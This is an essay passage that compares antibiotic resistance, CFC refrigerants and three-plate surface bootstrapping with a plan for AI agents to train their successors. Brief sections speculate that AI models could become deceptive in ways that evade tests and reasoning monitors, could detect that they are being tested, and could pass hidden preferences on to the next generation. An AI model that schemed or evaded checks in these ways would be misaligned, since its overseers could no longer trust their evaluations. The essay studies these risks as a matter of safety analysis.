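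The virus now exists in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Smallpox*. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* recounts that WHO's member states resolved in 1996 to destroy the remaining stocks in 1999, but they missed that date. Most people born since the 1970s have never had the vaccine, so an escaped virus could spread further today than in 1978. This is a displaced risk, but it is very small compared with the 1.5 to 2 million deaths a year that it replaced, and the virus is kept in known places that governments can guard.

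### How bacteria become resistant

WHO's malaria campaign, which spent more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, relied heavily on the insecticide DDT. Mosquitoes in many areas became resistant to it, just as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

An antibiotic attacks something that bacteria need, such as the wall around each cell. Random mutations occasionally produce a bacterium that the drug cannot harm, perhaps because the drug no longer fits its target or because the cell breaks the drug down. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another. Even if the drug causes none of these changes, it makes resistance more common by killing the susceptible bacteria and leaving the resistant ones to multiply.

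Suppose a population of one billion bacteria, spreading from patient to patient in a hospital, contains 100 that resist a drug. Each treatment kills 99.9% of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones. The survivors then multiply until there are a billion again before the next treatment. The example uses bacteria that spread between patients because the immune system of a single patient would often clear the survivors.

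| Treatment | Resistant share before | Bacteria killed | Resistant share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 11 |
| Third | 1 in 11 | 91% | 99 in 100 |
| Fourth | 99 in 100 | 1% | nearly all |

Each treatment kills none of the resistant bacteria and all but one in 1,000 of the susceptible ones, so the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria rises a thousandfold. After n treatments it is r × 1,000ⁿ, where r is the starting ratio. A doctor who judged the drug only by how many bacteria it killed would see no difference between the first two treatments, despite this increase. The third would seem slightly less effective, and the fourth would fail. To predict the failure, the doctor would need to test for resistant bacteria directly.

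Resistance declines slowly after the drug is stopped. Resistant bacteria often grow slightly more slowly than susceptible ones, so their share of the population falls when no drug is present. If the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria fell by 10% each time the population regrew without treatment, reversing a thousandfold increase from one treatment would take about 66 rounds of regrowth (0.9⁶⁶ is roughly 0.001). Some resistance barely slows growth, so it takes even longer to decline.

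Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about this in his Nobel lecture in December 1945, when the drug was just becoming widely available. He had seen bacteria in the laboratory become resistant after exposure to doses too small to kill them. He feared that people would one day buy penicillin in shops and take too little. In his example, a man treats his own sore throat with too little penicillin and infects his wife with resistant bacteria, and she dies because the drug no longer works. Fleming advised using enough. A full dose helps against partly resistant bacteria, but it gives fully resistant ones the same advantage as in the table.

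### The cost of resistance

Bacterial resistance directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021 that working drugs would have prevented, according to a study in *The Lancet*. Resistant infections played some part in about 4.7 million deaths that year. That figure includes the 1.14 million, although The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) treats the two as separate groups. The study also projects 39.1 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050, with a low estimate of 33 million, as EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026) reports. The 39.1 million projection averages about 1.5 million deaths a year, close to the toll of smallpox in 1967.

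Such estimates rest on thin data in many poor countries, where few laboratories test for resistance, but resistance is clearly rising. WHO's 2025 surveillance report found that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 resisted antibiotics. Pharmaphorum's *WHO sounds alarm over rising tide of antibiotic resistance* reports that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in more than 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO tracks.

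Resistant infections are rising even in regions with good hospitals. In Europe, resistant infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, rose by an estimated 72% between 2019 and 2025, against a target of a 5% fall, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). Resistant *E. coli* infections rose by more than 16%, against a target of a 10% fall.

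Antibiotics are still a successful fix. Five in six of the infections in WHO's survey did not show resistance, and the drugs make surgery, childbirth and cancer treatment safer. But their success depends on how people use them, which is the sort of problem Weinberg hoped technology would avoid. A patient benefits from taking an antibiotic today, while the harm from a little more resistance falls mostly on strangers later. Keeping the drugs effective therefore requires restraint from millions of doctors, patients and farmers.

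Doctors can slow resistance by using antibiotics only against bacteria, choosing a drug that suits the infection and preventing infections. These measures require money and testing. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries have national plans, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries say their plans are both funded and fully implemented. Only 36% have a national reference laboratory equipped to test for the selected bacteria and fungi. In countries without one, resistance can spread before anyone notices that treatment is getting worse, much as it did in the second row of the table.

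### New drugs, including those that AI designs

A new antibiotic gives doctors back the advantage for a while. It helps most if it attacks bacteria in a new way, because resistance to an old drug often protects bacteria against similar drugs. US regulators have approved a few dozen antibiotics over the past 45 years, but most are variants of earlier drugs, according to MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria*. Two exceptions are zoliflodacin and gepotidacin, which CIDRAP's *Report highlights ‘spots of progress’ in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics* describes as the first new oral treatments for gonorrhoea in decades.

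The supply of new antibiotics is thin. According to the consultancy Alacrita, WHO counted 90 antibacterial candidates in clinical development in October 2025, of which only three were under regulatory review. A new antibiotic also earns its maker little money, because doctors should use it rarely, saving it for infections that nothing else can treat.

AI has made finding candidate antibiotics much quicker. In August 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described two antibiotics from among more than 36 million computer-generated molecules. For the first, aimed at gonorrhoea, models generated about 7 million compounds and predicted that roughly 1,000 would work. The team chose 80, but chemical suppliers could make only two. One, NG1, killed resistant gonorrhoea bacteria in a dish and worked in infected mice. For the second, the team made and tested 22 compounds against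 drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. Six showed strong activity in a dish, and the best, DN1, cleared a skin infection in mice. Both drugs appear to disrupt bacterial membranes in new ways, and a nonprofit is now modifying them for further tests.

Human trials are slower. Jon Stokes of McMaster University, whose laboratory uses AI to find and study drugs, discovered the antibiotic enterololin in 2025. It kills certain harmful gut bacteria and spares the rest, so it should not select for resistance in harmless bacteria. Dillon (2026), in *McMaster researcher awarded more than $2M from Weston Family Foundation*, reports that in April Stokes hoped to begin human trials in three to four years. When Nature's *AI has designed thousands of potential antibiotics. Will any work?* surveyed the field, no AI-designed antibiotic had entered human trials.

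In October 2026 the company Radical Numerics (2026) announced that doctors had given one patient phages, viruses that kill bacteria, designed by its AI model Omnii-1. In the laboratory, the phages eliminated a sample of the patient's resistant *E. coli*. The company has not said whether the patient got better (EconoTimes, *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient*, 2026). Bacteria can also evolve resistance to phages, although designers may be able to alter a phage faster than chemists can replace a drug.

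Faster discovery could keep infections treatable if new treatments passed their trials more quickly than bacteria adapted to the old ones. That would be a real gain, but new treatments would have to keep arriving in time indefinitely. GARDP (2026), a nonprofit partnership that develops antibiotics, argues that AI will not solve antibiotic resistance without clinical progress, better economic incentives and careful use. The prospect of new drugs can even do harm if it encourages people to overuse the ones they already have.

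### Whether an AI system is a stable target

A trained AI system is a stable target in that a developer can keep a copy unchanged and test it as often as needed. But training makes the system more like the bacteria, because if developers train repeatedly against a test that catches 99.9% of deceptive answers, the deception that survives will increasingly be the kind the test misses. OpenAI has already seen monitors that read a model's reasoning become less reliable. The comparison is imperfect because people control the selection in training. Doctors cannot recall a resistant strain once it has spread, but a developer can return to an earlier version of a model, change the test, or keep some tests out of training so that the model never adapts to them. Hidden tests offer less protection if developers keep choosing whichever model passes them, because that is also selection. They may also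 fail against a scheming model, which, unlike a bacterium, could detect that it was being tested.

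## Refrigerants: a fix that moved the harm

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that chemists introduced around 1930, largely ended the poisonings and fires that earlier refrigerants had caused. Unlike antibiotics, which eventually stop working as bacteria evolve resistance, CFCs kept doing the job they were designed for. But they damaged the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light, and nobody suspected this for more than four decades.

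### A gas that was safe to breathe

A refrigerator lets a liquid evaporate inside the cabinet, which absorbs heat, then compresses the vapour so that it condenses outside and releases the heat. The liquid has to boil well below room temperature. The refrigerants used in the 1920s did, but they were dangerous. Ammonia and sulphur dioxide burn the lungs, propane and isobutane can explode, and methyl chloride is poisonous and smells so faint that a leak might not wake a sleeping family. In 1929 doctors in Chicago reported deaths from methyl chloride that had leaked from household refrigerators.

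General Motors owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, and in 1928 it gave the problem to Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had earlier added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. Midgley and the chemists Albert Henne and Robert McNary wanted a stable, nonflammable and nontoxic compound with a suitable boiling point. They used the periodic table to narrow the search. Only a few elements form compounds that evaporate easily enough, and among those, flammability falls from left to right across the table, while toxicity falls from heavier elements to lighter ones. Both trends pointed to fluorine, which most chemists avoided because they assumed its compounds were poisonous. The team replaced two of the chlorine atoms in carbon tetrachloride with fluorine and obtained CFC-12, which boils at about −30°C.

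A guinea pig that breathed the gas under a glass jar was unharmed. This was partly luck, because the team had five bottles of a key ingredient and the first one they opened was the only pure one. The other four would have contaminated the gas with phosgene, a deadly poison, and Midgley later thought the team would have given up if they had used one of those first. The US Bureau of Mines then exposed dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs to CFC-12 for hours a day over several weeks and found little harm. In April 1930 Midgley showed the American Chemical Society that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle.

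These were good tests. They covered the dangers that had killed people, an outside body repeated the most important test, and the results have held up. Manufacturers went on to use CFCs in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids, and by 1974 they were making roughly 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types. Nearly all of it was bound to escape eventually.

CFCs passed every test that anyone ran, but nobody tested what happened to them after they escaped. A chemist in 1930 would have struggled to work out the answer, because no instrument could detect such faint traces in the air. Laboratory experiments had already shown that chlorine breaks down ozone, but nobody recognised until the 1970s that it could do the same to the ozone layer. Still, a chemist could have asked the question without any new science, because a gas that nothing breaks down has to build up somewhere.

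### How CFCs destroy ozone

Most gases that people release do not last long in the lower atmosphere. Rain washes some out and sunlight breaks up others. Hydroxyl radicals, which are highly reactive fragments made of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, attack many of the rest by pulling off a hydrogen atom. CFCs barely dissolve in rain, do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the ground and contain no hydrogen. The stability that made CFC-12 safe indoors therefore lets it survive for about a century, long enough for air currents to carry it into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is. Three reactions follow:

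1. Strong ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule: CF₂Cl₂ + light → CF₂Cl + Cl.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom emerges from the third reaction unchanged and can repeat the second. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound such as hydrogen chloride.

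Ozone loss is much more severe over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the harmless compounds back into chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which can destroy most of the ozone in that layer of air within weeks.

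### From suspicion to law

The British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, using a sensitive instrument he had invented. He wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered what eventually happened to the CFCs. He and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his laboratory, published the answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

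Governments now had a plausible warning but no observed damage. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) made its first global statement on the risk the next year (WMO, 2025). The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Meanwhile, official forecasts became more reassuring. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, which it lowered to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The models were improving, but they all left out the reactions on polar clouds, so comparing them with each other could not have exposed the omission.

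In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay, measured with an old instrument on the ground, had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level, and scientists define the ozone "hole" as the area where the reading is below 220 (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*). NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors and the team had not yet confirmed them.

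Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting substances, on 16 September 1987. Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or a change in the winds had caused the hole. Research aircraft flying through it during those weeks found that chlorine monoxide rose sharply where ozone fell, but the analysis that provided the proof came out shortly after the negotiations ended. Scientists had first suspected harm 44 years after Midgley's demonstration and measured serious damage 11 years later, two years before the treaty. NOAA (2022) credits Molina's later laboratory experiments with explaining how the polar clouds activate chlorine.

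The first version of the treaty would only have halved CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s, which was too little to stop chlorine from accumulating. But governments had agreed to review the science regularly, and they tightened the limits in 1990 and again in 1992. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

The measurements, the treaty and the substitutes depended on one another. DuPont, the largest producer, had shelved its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. A company that switched alone would have lost customers to cheaper CFCs, so the substitutes needed a law that bound its competitors too. Governments would hardly have banned CFCs if that had meant giving up refrigeration. Without the readings from Halley Bay, neither companies nor governments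 would have had much reason to hurry. Repairing this fix required an agreement that every country eventually joined, which is the kind of cooperation Weinberg hoped technology would make unnecessary. It helped that only a few companies made CFCs.

### Each replacement and its side effects

The first replacements were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). They contain hydrogen, so hydroxyl radicals destroy most of them before they reach the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) came next. They contain no chlorine and do not significantly deplete ozone. Both are greenhouse gases. The usual measure of their effect on the climate is global warming potential, the warming that a tonne of gas causes over 100 years compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide.

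| Refrigerant | Type | Average lifetime in the air | Ozone damage per tonne (CFC-11 = 1) | Global warming potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | CFC | about 100 years | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | HCFC | about 12 years | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | HFC | about 14 years | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFO-1234yf | HFO | under two weeks | 0 | below 1 |

The switch to HFCs only partly traded damage to the ozone layer for damage to the climate, though people often describe it as a swap. In car air conditioners it reduced both harms, because a kilogram of leaked CFC-12 did as much warming as 10.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a kilogram of HFC-134a does as much as 1.4 tonnes. But many home air conditioners moved from HCFC-22 to R-410A, an HFC blend that does more warming, equivalent to nearly 2.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per kilogram. Growth was the greater problem, because billions of people were beginning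 to buy cooling equipment.

HFCs also differ from CFCs in that scientists understood the side effect early. They had known since the 1970s that such gases trap heat, and the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty covered HFCs. Under the Montreal Protocol, however, countries judged substitutes by their effect on ozone, and by that standard HFCs were excellent.

Governments dealt with this in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. Rich countries must cut their use by 85% by 2036, and other countries by 80% or 85% in the 2040s. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an official estimate that the amendment avoids 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The amendment seems to be working so far. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all countries have met their first targets, and world production and consumption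 of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

### The newest refrigerants

Many manufacturers are now turning to hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), such as the HFO-1234yf in most new cars. Hydroxyl radicals readily attack the carbon-carbon double bond in these molecules, so the gas breaks down within days. This avoids the persistence that let CFCs reach the stratosphere, but the fragments still end up in the environment.

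HFO-1234yf turns almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which falls in rain and barely breaks down in nature. Some HFCs and anaesthetics also produce it. Researchers have found that wheat takes up TFA more readily than related chemicals with longer carbon chains. In one experiment, TFA made a sandy soil more acidic and reduced its bacteria and soluble nutrients. Some scientists argue that TFA already meets the conditions for a planetary-scale threat.

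The United Nations panel that studies the environmental effects of these chemicals disagrees. EFCTC, a European industry body for fluorocarbon producers, quotes the panel's 2024 conclusion that TFA poses a "de minimis" (negligible) risk to aquatic ecosystems. The panel says the same about people exposed to TFA in surface water at current concentrations. EFCTC has an interest in the answer, but the panel is independent of it, and nobody has shown widespread harm from present levels. The limit to current concentrations still matters because TFA accumulates. If it proves harmful at some higher level, stopping emissions will not bring the level down for a very long time.

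A second concern is that a small share of HFO molecules react with ozone in the lower atmosphere. EFCTC's *Recent paper on reaction of HFOs and HCFOs with ozone* discusses experiments by Garavagno and colleagues, which found that these reactions produce some HFC-23, an extremely strong greenhouse gas, and even a CFC. EFCTC replies that the effect on the climate is tiny, and a simple calculation suggests why. HFC-23 has a warming potential of 14,800, so if one in every thousand molecules of HFO-1234yf became HFC-23, the refrigerant's warming potential would rise by only about 9, still far below that of HFC-134a.

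Scientists are at least asking what happens to these refrigerants while the switch is still under way. Engineers also have a fluorine-free alternative. Many new household refrigerators use isobutane, one of the flammable gases that CFCs were meant to replace. Better engineering has made the fire risk manageable, because a modern refrigerator needs only a small amount of the gas in a sealed circuit.

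### How far the ozone layer has recovered

WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publish a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. In the 2022 edition, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary of the next edition is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

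The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because the polar vortex was unusually strong, and NOAA still expects recovery later this century. The amount of chlorine and bromine in the air is a steadier measure. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. UNEP (2023) found that chlorine from the substances the treaty controls was falling by about 15 parts per trillion a year, close to what the previous assessment had projected.

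Measurement also helps governments enforce the treaty. In 2018 scientists noticed that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than it should have if nobody was making it, a problem that the countries' own reports had not shown. Researchers used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the excess CFC-11 to eastern China, and emissions then dropped.

Some leaks are legal because the treaty exempts CFCs and similar gases that factories use as raw material for other chemicals (feedstock). Negotiators made this exemption because they assumed that hardly any of the gas would escape. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) describes an international team's calculations based on measured emissions. If these emissions continue at today's rate, full recovery will slip from about 2066 to 2073, though the delay could be anywhere from six to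 eleven years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) also lists spacecraft debris as a possible cause of delay.

Support for monitoring is weakening. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery. When governments met in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's Ozone Secretariat told them that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had gone out of use. They agreed on $695 million to help poorer countries over the next three years, but not on how to run new monitoring stations. They also discussed HFC-23, a by-product that escapes from factories and whose reported emissions still do not match measurements of the air. With fewer stations, another case like the one in eastern China could go on longer before anyone noticed.

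### Untested properties of AI systems

A safety assessment of an AI system could fail as the tests of CFC-12 did, with every individual result correct. Developers test for faults they already know about, such as deception and cheating, and they have to rely on proxies for alignment. An untested property might be harmless in any single trial and matter only when the system is in wide use. Suppose Agent N slightly prefers one way of reasoning and passes that preference on in the training examples it writes for Agent N+1. Each example might look fine to a reviewer, while the preference grows stronger with every generation. Fifty-seven years passed between the first demonstration of CFCs and the treaty, and the repair will take most of this century. That delay was tolerable because the damage built up gradually and the gas could not influence the scientists studying it. A developer that replaces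 its AI research agents every few months would have far less time to find a fault, and the faulty system would be helping to write the next assessment.

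## Precision machine tools: accuracy from less accurate tools

Lathes, drills and other machine tools cut the metal parts of other machines, including new machine tools. Around 1800 a good lathe worked to roughly a tenth of a millimetre. Engineers used such lathes to build better ones, and the most precise machines now work to within a few millionths of a millimetre. Errors shrank over the generations even though each generation of tools made the next, and supporters of the AI plan hope for the same kind of bootstrapping.

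### How errors pass from a tool to its work

A screw-cutting lathe turns a metal rod while a long lead screw pulls the cutting tool along it. If the threads of the lead screw bunch together in one place, the tool slows down there and the new threads bunch together too. Scientific American's *Machinery and Tools as they are* said in 1853 that every screw from such a lathe copies the "merits and defects" of the lead screw. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw* likewise says that the lathe of Henry Maudslay, a London engineer, could transfer to the work only the accuracy its maker had built into it.

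A copy also picks up new errors from vibration and worn bearings, so each generation of tools should be slightly worse than the last. To make a more accurate tool, the maker has to find and remove the errors, which seems to require something more accurate to measure them against.

### Three plates instead of two

Flat surfaces are the simplest example of getting accuracy from less accurate tools. A lathe's cutting tool slides along flat guideways, so a bump in a guideway causes an error in the part being cut. Workshops check flatness with a surface plate, a heavy slab of cast iron with a very flat top, but somebody has to make the first surface plate without another to check it against.

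To make flat surfaces, workers used to file and grind two pieces of iron until they fitted together. But a slightly hollow plate fits a slightly domed one just as well as two flat plates fit each other, according to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*. Joseph Whitworth, a Manchester toolmaker, made the remedy famous around 1840. In his own account, in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, he coated one plate thinly with colouring matter and rubbed another over it. The colour came off on the high spots, and he scraped these down by hand until the two plates fitted. He then adjusted a third plate to fit both, which would have been impossible if one was hollow and the other domed.

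Whitworth probably did not invent the method. He had worked for Maudslay, and the museum says he followed Maudslay in matching three plates. *Gauge Blocks* (Doiron, 2008) also credits Maudslay with the earliest recorded use of surface plates, decades before industry was ready to adopt them.

Suppose the middle of plate A lies 6 micrometres below its edges. (A human hair is about 70 micrometres thick.) A worker fits plates B and C to A in turn, which leaves the middle of each 6 micrometres above its edges. Both plates now fit A, but when the worker puts B and C face to face, they touch only in the middle and leave a gap of 12 micrometres around the edges.

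Let A, B and C stand for the three errors, positive for a dome and negative for a hollow. Two plates fit when their errors add up to zero, so if every pair fits:

- A + B = 0
- B + C = 0
- A + C = 0

Adding the first and last equations and subtracting the middle one gives 2A = 0. Plate A is therefore flat, and so are the other two. Two plates give only one equation, A + B = 0, which a hollow plate and a matching domed plate also satisfy.

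Real plates never fit perfectly, but the algebra still limits the error. If no pair is out by more than t, then 2A cannot exceed 3t, so no plate is more than 1.5t from flat. A worker who can detect a misfit of one micrometre can therefore make plates flat to within 1.5 micrometres without a flat reference surface.

The same comparisons show what to scrape. Charles Holtzapffel, a London toolmaker whose firm had also employed Whitworth, set out the procedure in the 1840s. His *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers* explains that the worker takes the two plates with the same kind of error and scrapes them equally until they fit each other. The third plate, fitted to one of them and tried against the other, acts as the "arbiter". In the example, taking exactly 6 micrometres off the middle of B and C would make both flat, but nobody scrapes that evenly. The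 table shows what happens if the worker takes 7 micrometres off B and 5 off C.

| Step | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C | Worst misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fitting B and C to A | −6 | +6 | +6 | B with C, 12 |
| After scraping B and C to fit each other | −6 | −1 | +1 | A with B, 7 |
| After refitting A to B | +1 | −1 | +1 | A with C, 2 |

One round has reduced the largest error from 6 micrometres to 1, and A and C are now the similar pair for the next round. In general, if the worker takes a fraction s too much off one plate and the same fraction too little off the other, the new error is s times the old one, and here s is 1/6. Holtzapffel insisted on equal scraping because if all the metal comes off one plate, s is 1 and the error never shrinks. If s is below 1, even a clumsy worker makes progress until the errors are too small for the colouring matter to show.

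In *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates*, Holtzapffel expected three or four repetitions to be enough for wooden straight-edges, which need the same treatment along a single edge. Plates took much longer, because a worker who scraped one spot too deeply had to lower the rest of the surface to match. He also warned that the last rounds needed the most care, since the plates could get worse without anyone noticing.

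### An error that three plates can share

The algebra uses a single number for each plate's error. One number can describe a dome or a hollow, but not a twist, in which two opposite corners are high and the other two are low. To put two plates face to face, the worker turns one over like the cover of a book, so its left side meets the other plate's right side and each high corner meets a low one. Three plates with exactly the same twist therefore fit in every pair, although none is flat.

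Ash demonstrates this in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* with three squares of paper, marking each corner H for high or L for low. The remedy is to repeat the comparisons after turning one plate in each pair by 90 degrees. High corners then meet high corners, and the plates no longer fit. The third plate is still needed, because a round dome fits its matching hollow at any angle.

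At least one shape that isn't flat can pass both tests, although Ash believed that only flat plates could. Suppose a plate is divided into eight equal wedges, like slices of a cake, that are alternately high and low. Three such plates fit together in every pair, and they still fit after a quarter turn because the pattern repeats every 90 degrees. An eighth of a turn brings the high wedges together and exposes the error. The method proves that the plates are flat only if the worker makes enough different comparisons to rule out every other shape.

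### Better screws from bad ones

Maudslay faced a similar problem with lead screws, because he had no accurate one to copy. Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay* describes a tool from about 1800 in which a slanted knife cut its own spiral path into a rod of hardwood or soft metal. Maudslay used these rods as temporary lead screws for cutting permanent ones in steel.

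He then tried to stop their errors from carrying over. According to Holtzapffel, in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, he turned the lead screw end for end, used different stretches of it, and sometimes linked two lead screws with a bar whose midpoint moved the cutting tool. If one screw was 0.04 millimetres ahead at some point and the other was 0.02 millimetres behind, the tool would be only 0.01 millimetres ahead. Any error both screws shared would still be copied in full into the work.

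Maudslay used these methods to make a brass screw about seven feet long that was wrong by less than a sixteenth of an inch, or one part in 1,300. He then used it to cut a better one. As the faulty screw moved the cutting tool forward, a lever followed a slightly slanted bar and drew the tool back a little. The lever's arms were in the ratio 10 to 1, so slanting the bar by five-eighths of an inch over its whole length moved the tool back by a sixteenth of an inch. Once Maudslay knew the size of the error, he could cancel it without having a perfect screw, but he could find the error only by comparing his screw with a standard measure. He needed that standard because the length of an inch is a convention, unlike flatness, which can be established with three plates alone.

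Maudslay's friend Barton was working on the same problem with a different mechanism, which moved the tool with a chain or flexible band. Each man made a 15-inch screw with the same thread spacing. Side by side, the two screws matched along their whole length and seemed perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined them with two powerful microscopes and found both full of errors. The threads were closer together in some places than in others, and even their angle was irregular.

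The two methods were different, but the comparison by eye was too coarse to show small faults in either screw. Troughton had no perfect screw to compare them with, so he measured groups of 20, 50 or 100 threads at different places on the same screw, since equal numbers of threads should cover equal lengths. Both makers tried again and eventually succeeded.

By the 1880s, makers were grinding the best screws to even out the thread, rather than simply copying them. In Encyclopædia Britannica's *Screw*, the American physicist Henry Rowland explained how to grind a steel screw inside a nut about 11 inches long, with emery powder and oil between them. A long nut that fits tightly in one position will stick in another unless the thread is the same everywhere, so the powder grinds away the differences. The worker had to turn the nut end for end every ten minutes for two weeks. A machine with such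 a screw could mark a six-inch scale with no line more than a hundred-thousandth of an inch (about 0.25 micrometres) out of place.

Rowland also had a test for errors that repeated with every turn of the screw. The maker used the machine to rule fine lines on a glass plate, cut the plate in two, and laid one half over the other, shifted by half the distance between the screw's threads. The shift put lines that were too far forward next to lines that were too far back, so the error appeared as wavy dark bands. As with the quarter turn of a surface plate, the maker found the fault by comparing the work with itself in a new position.

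### Measuring tools and the figures by period

Flat surfaces and accurate screws made better measuring tools possible. Whitworth combined the two in a measuring machine he showed at London's Great Exhibition of 1851. It could in theory detect a difference of a millionth of an inch, but it was unsuitable for ordinary workshops. The Science Museum Group's *Whitworth's workshop length measuring machine* describes a more practical model from 1871, accurate to 1/40,000 of an inch, or about 0.6 micrometres.

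Gauge blocks brought this accuracy to factories. They are small metal blocks of known length, with faces so flat that two blocks cling together when a worker slides one onto the other. Doiron credits the idea to C. E. Johansson, who worked at a Swedish rifle factory in 1896 and wanted to reduce how many gauges it had to keep. The length of a stack equals the sum of its blocks' lengths to within a fraction of a micrometre, so four blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 millimetres can make every whole number of millimetres from 1 to 15.

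Swyt (2001), in *Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST*, explains how the US National Bureau of Standards worked out how accurately it had to measure the blocks. A gauge had to be four or five times as accurate as the part it checked, and calibrating the gauge required a similar improvement. After a third such step, the Bureau had to be about 100 times as accurate as the factory. In ordinary use, accuracy is lost at every step from the standard to the part, so the standard's own accuracy has to come from outside this chain.

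The standard of length was at first a platinum-iridium bar near Paris whose two engraved lines defined the metre, and the Bureau worked from a duplicate. In 1922 the Bureau began measuring gauge blocks with light waves, which reduced the uncertainty tenfold. Governments redefined the metre in 1960 as a number of wavelengths of light, and in 1983 as the distance light travels in a fixed time. The standard is no longer a manufactured object that can wear out.

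The table combines Swyt's figures with Whitworth's and with one for an early lathe from The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800*.

| Work | Period | Accuracy in micrometres |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting parts on Maudslay's production lathe | about 1800 | roughly 100 |
| Normal precision machining | 1920–1940 | about 10 |
| Normal precision machining | 1980–2000 | under 1 |
| Measuring with Whitworth's workshop machine | 1871 | 0.6 |
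| Calibrating gauge blocks at the Bureau | before 1917 | 0.75 |
| Calibrating gauge blocks at the Bureau | 1922 | 0.075 |
| Calibrating gauge blocks at the Bureau | 1935 | 0.025 |
| Calibrating short gauge blocks at the Bureau's successor | 2001 | 0.008 |

Normal machining became at least 100 times as accurate over two centuries. Engineers defined accuracy differently in different periods, so only large differences like this one are meaningful. Specialised machines are more accurate still. *Recent Developments in Mechanical Ultraprecision Machining for Nano/Micro Device Manufacturing* traces them to the diamond cutting of metal mirrors between the 1950s and 1970s, and *Estimation of Minimum Uncut Chip Thickness during Precision and Micro-Machining Processes* puts their current accuracy at 0.0008 to 0.008 micrometres.

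The three-plate method is still useful when surfaces are measured with light. An interferometer measures a surface by the pattern that light waves form between the surface and a reference flat, so its readings combine the errors of both. In *Sub-nanometer flattening of a 45-cm long, 45-actuator x-ray deformable mirror* (2014), researchers measured three flats in different combinations, solved for the error of each along a line, and subtracted the reference flat's error from later readings. The correction was as large as 0.005 micrometres, significantly more than the remaining errors they wanted to detect in their mirror. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys many other ways to measure accurately without a calibrated reference.

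### Why this bootstrapping worked

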